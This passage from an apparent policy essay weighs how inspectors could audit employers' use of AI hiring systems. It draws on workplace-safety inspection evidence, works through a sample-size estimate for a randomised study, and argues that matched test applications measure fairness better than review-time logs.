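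The inspected company also has to be able to correct the fault. A factory owner can put a guard on a saw the same afternoon. An employer using a hiring system can lower the cut-off score or make managers read applicants' files, but can't retrain the provider's model. If the fault is in the model, the inspector's finding has to reach the provider, and in Europe it may first have to pass through a national authority and the AI Office. If it reaches the provider, one correction could help applicants at thousands of employers, whereas a guard on a saw protects workers at only one factory.

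California's inspectors were also trained safety specialists who could spend far longer than 20 minutes on a site. Their results are evidence for unannounced visits by officials who can impose fines, but only indirect evidence for short visits by officers who know little about the technology. Truck inspections are closer to these short visits in length and method, but the evidence that they have an effect is weaker.

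Levine and colleagues could measure the effect of inspections because injured workers file insurance claims whether or not an inspector visits. There is no similar record of unfair rejections, so an inspectorate would have to create its own measure and randomly choose which employers to visit first. Suppose that at 30 percent of employers the typical rejection gets less than ten seconds of review, and that visits reduce that share to 20 percent. If the inspectorate visited 400 employers and compared their logs a year later with those of 400 it had not visited, it would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. But managers who know that inspectors time their reviews may leave each file open for a minute without reading it. Sending matched applications to both groups would be a better test, because leaving a file open longer does not make the decision fairer.
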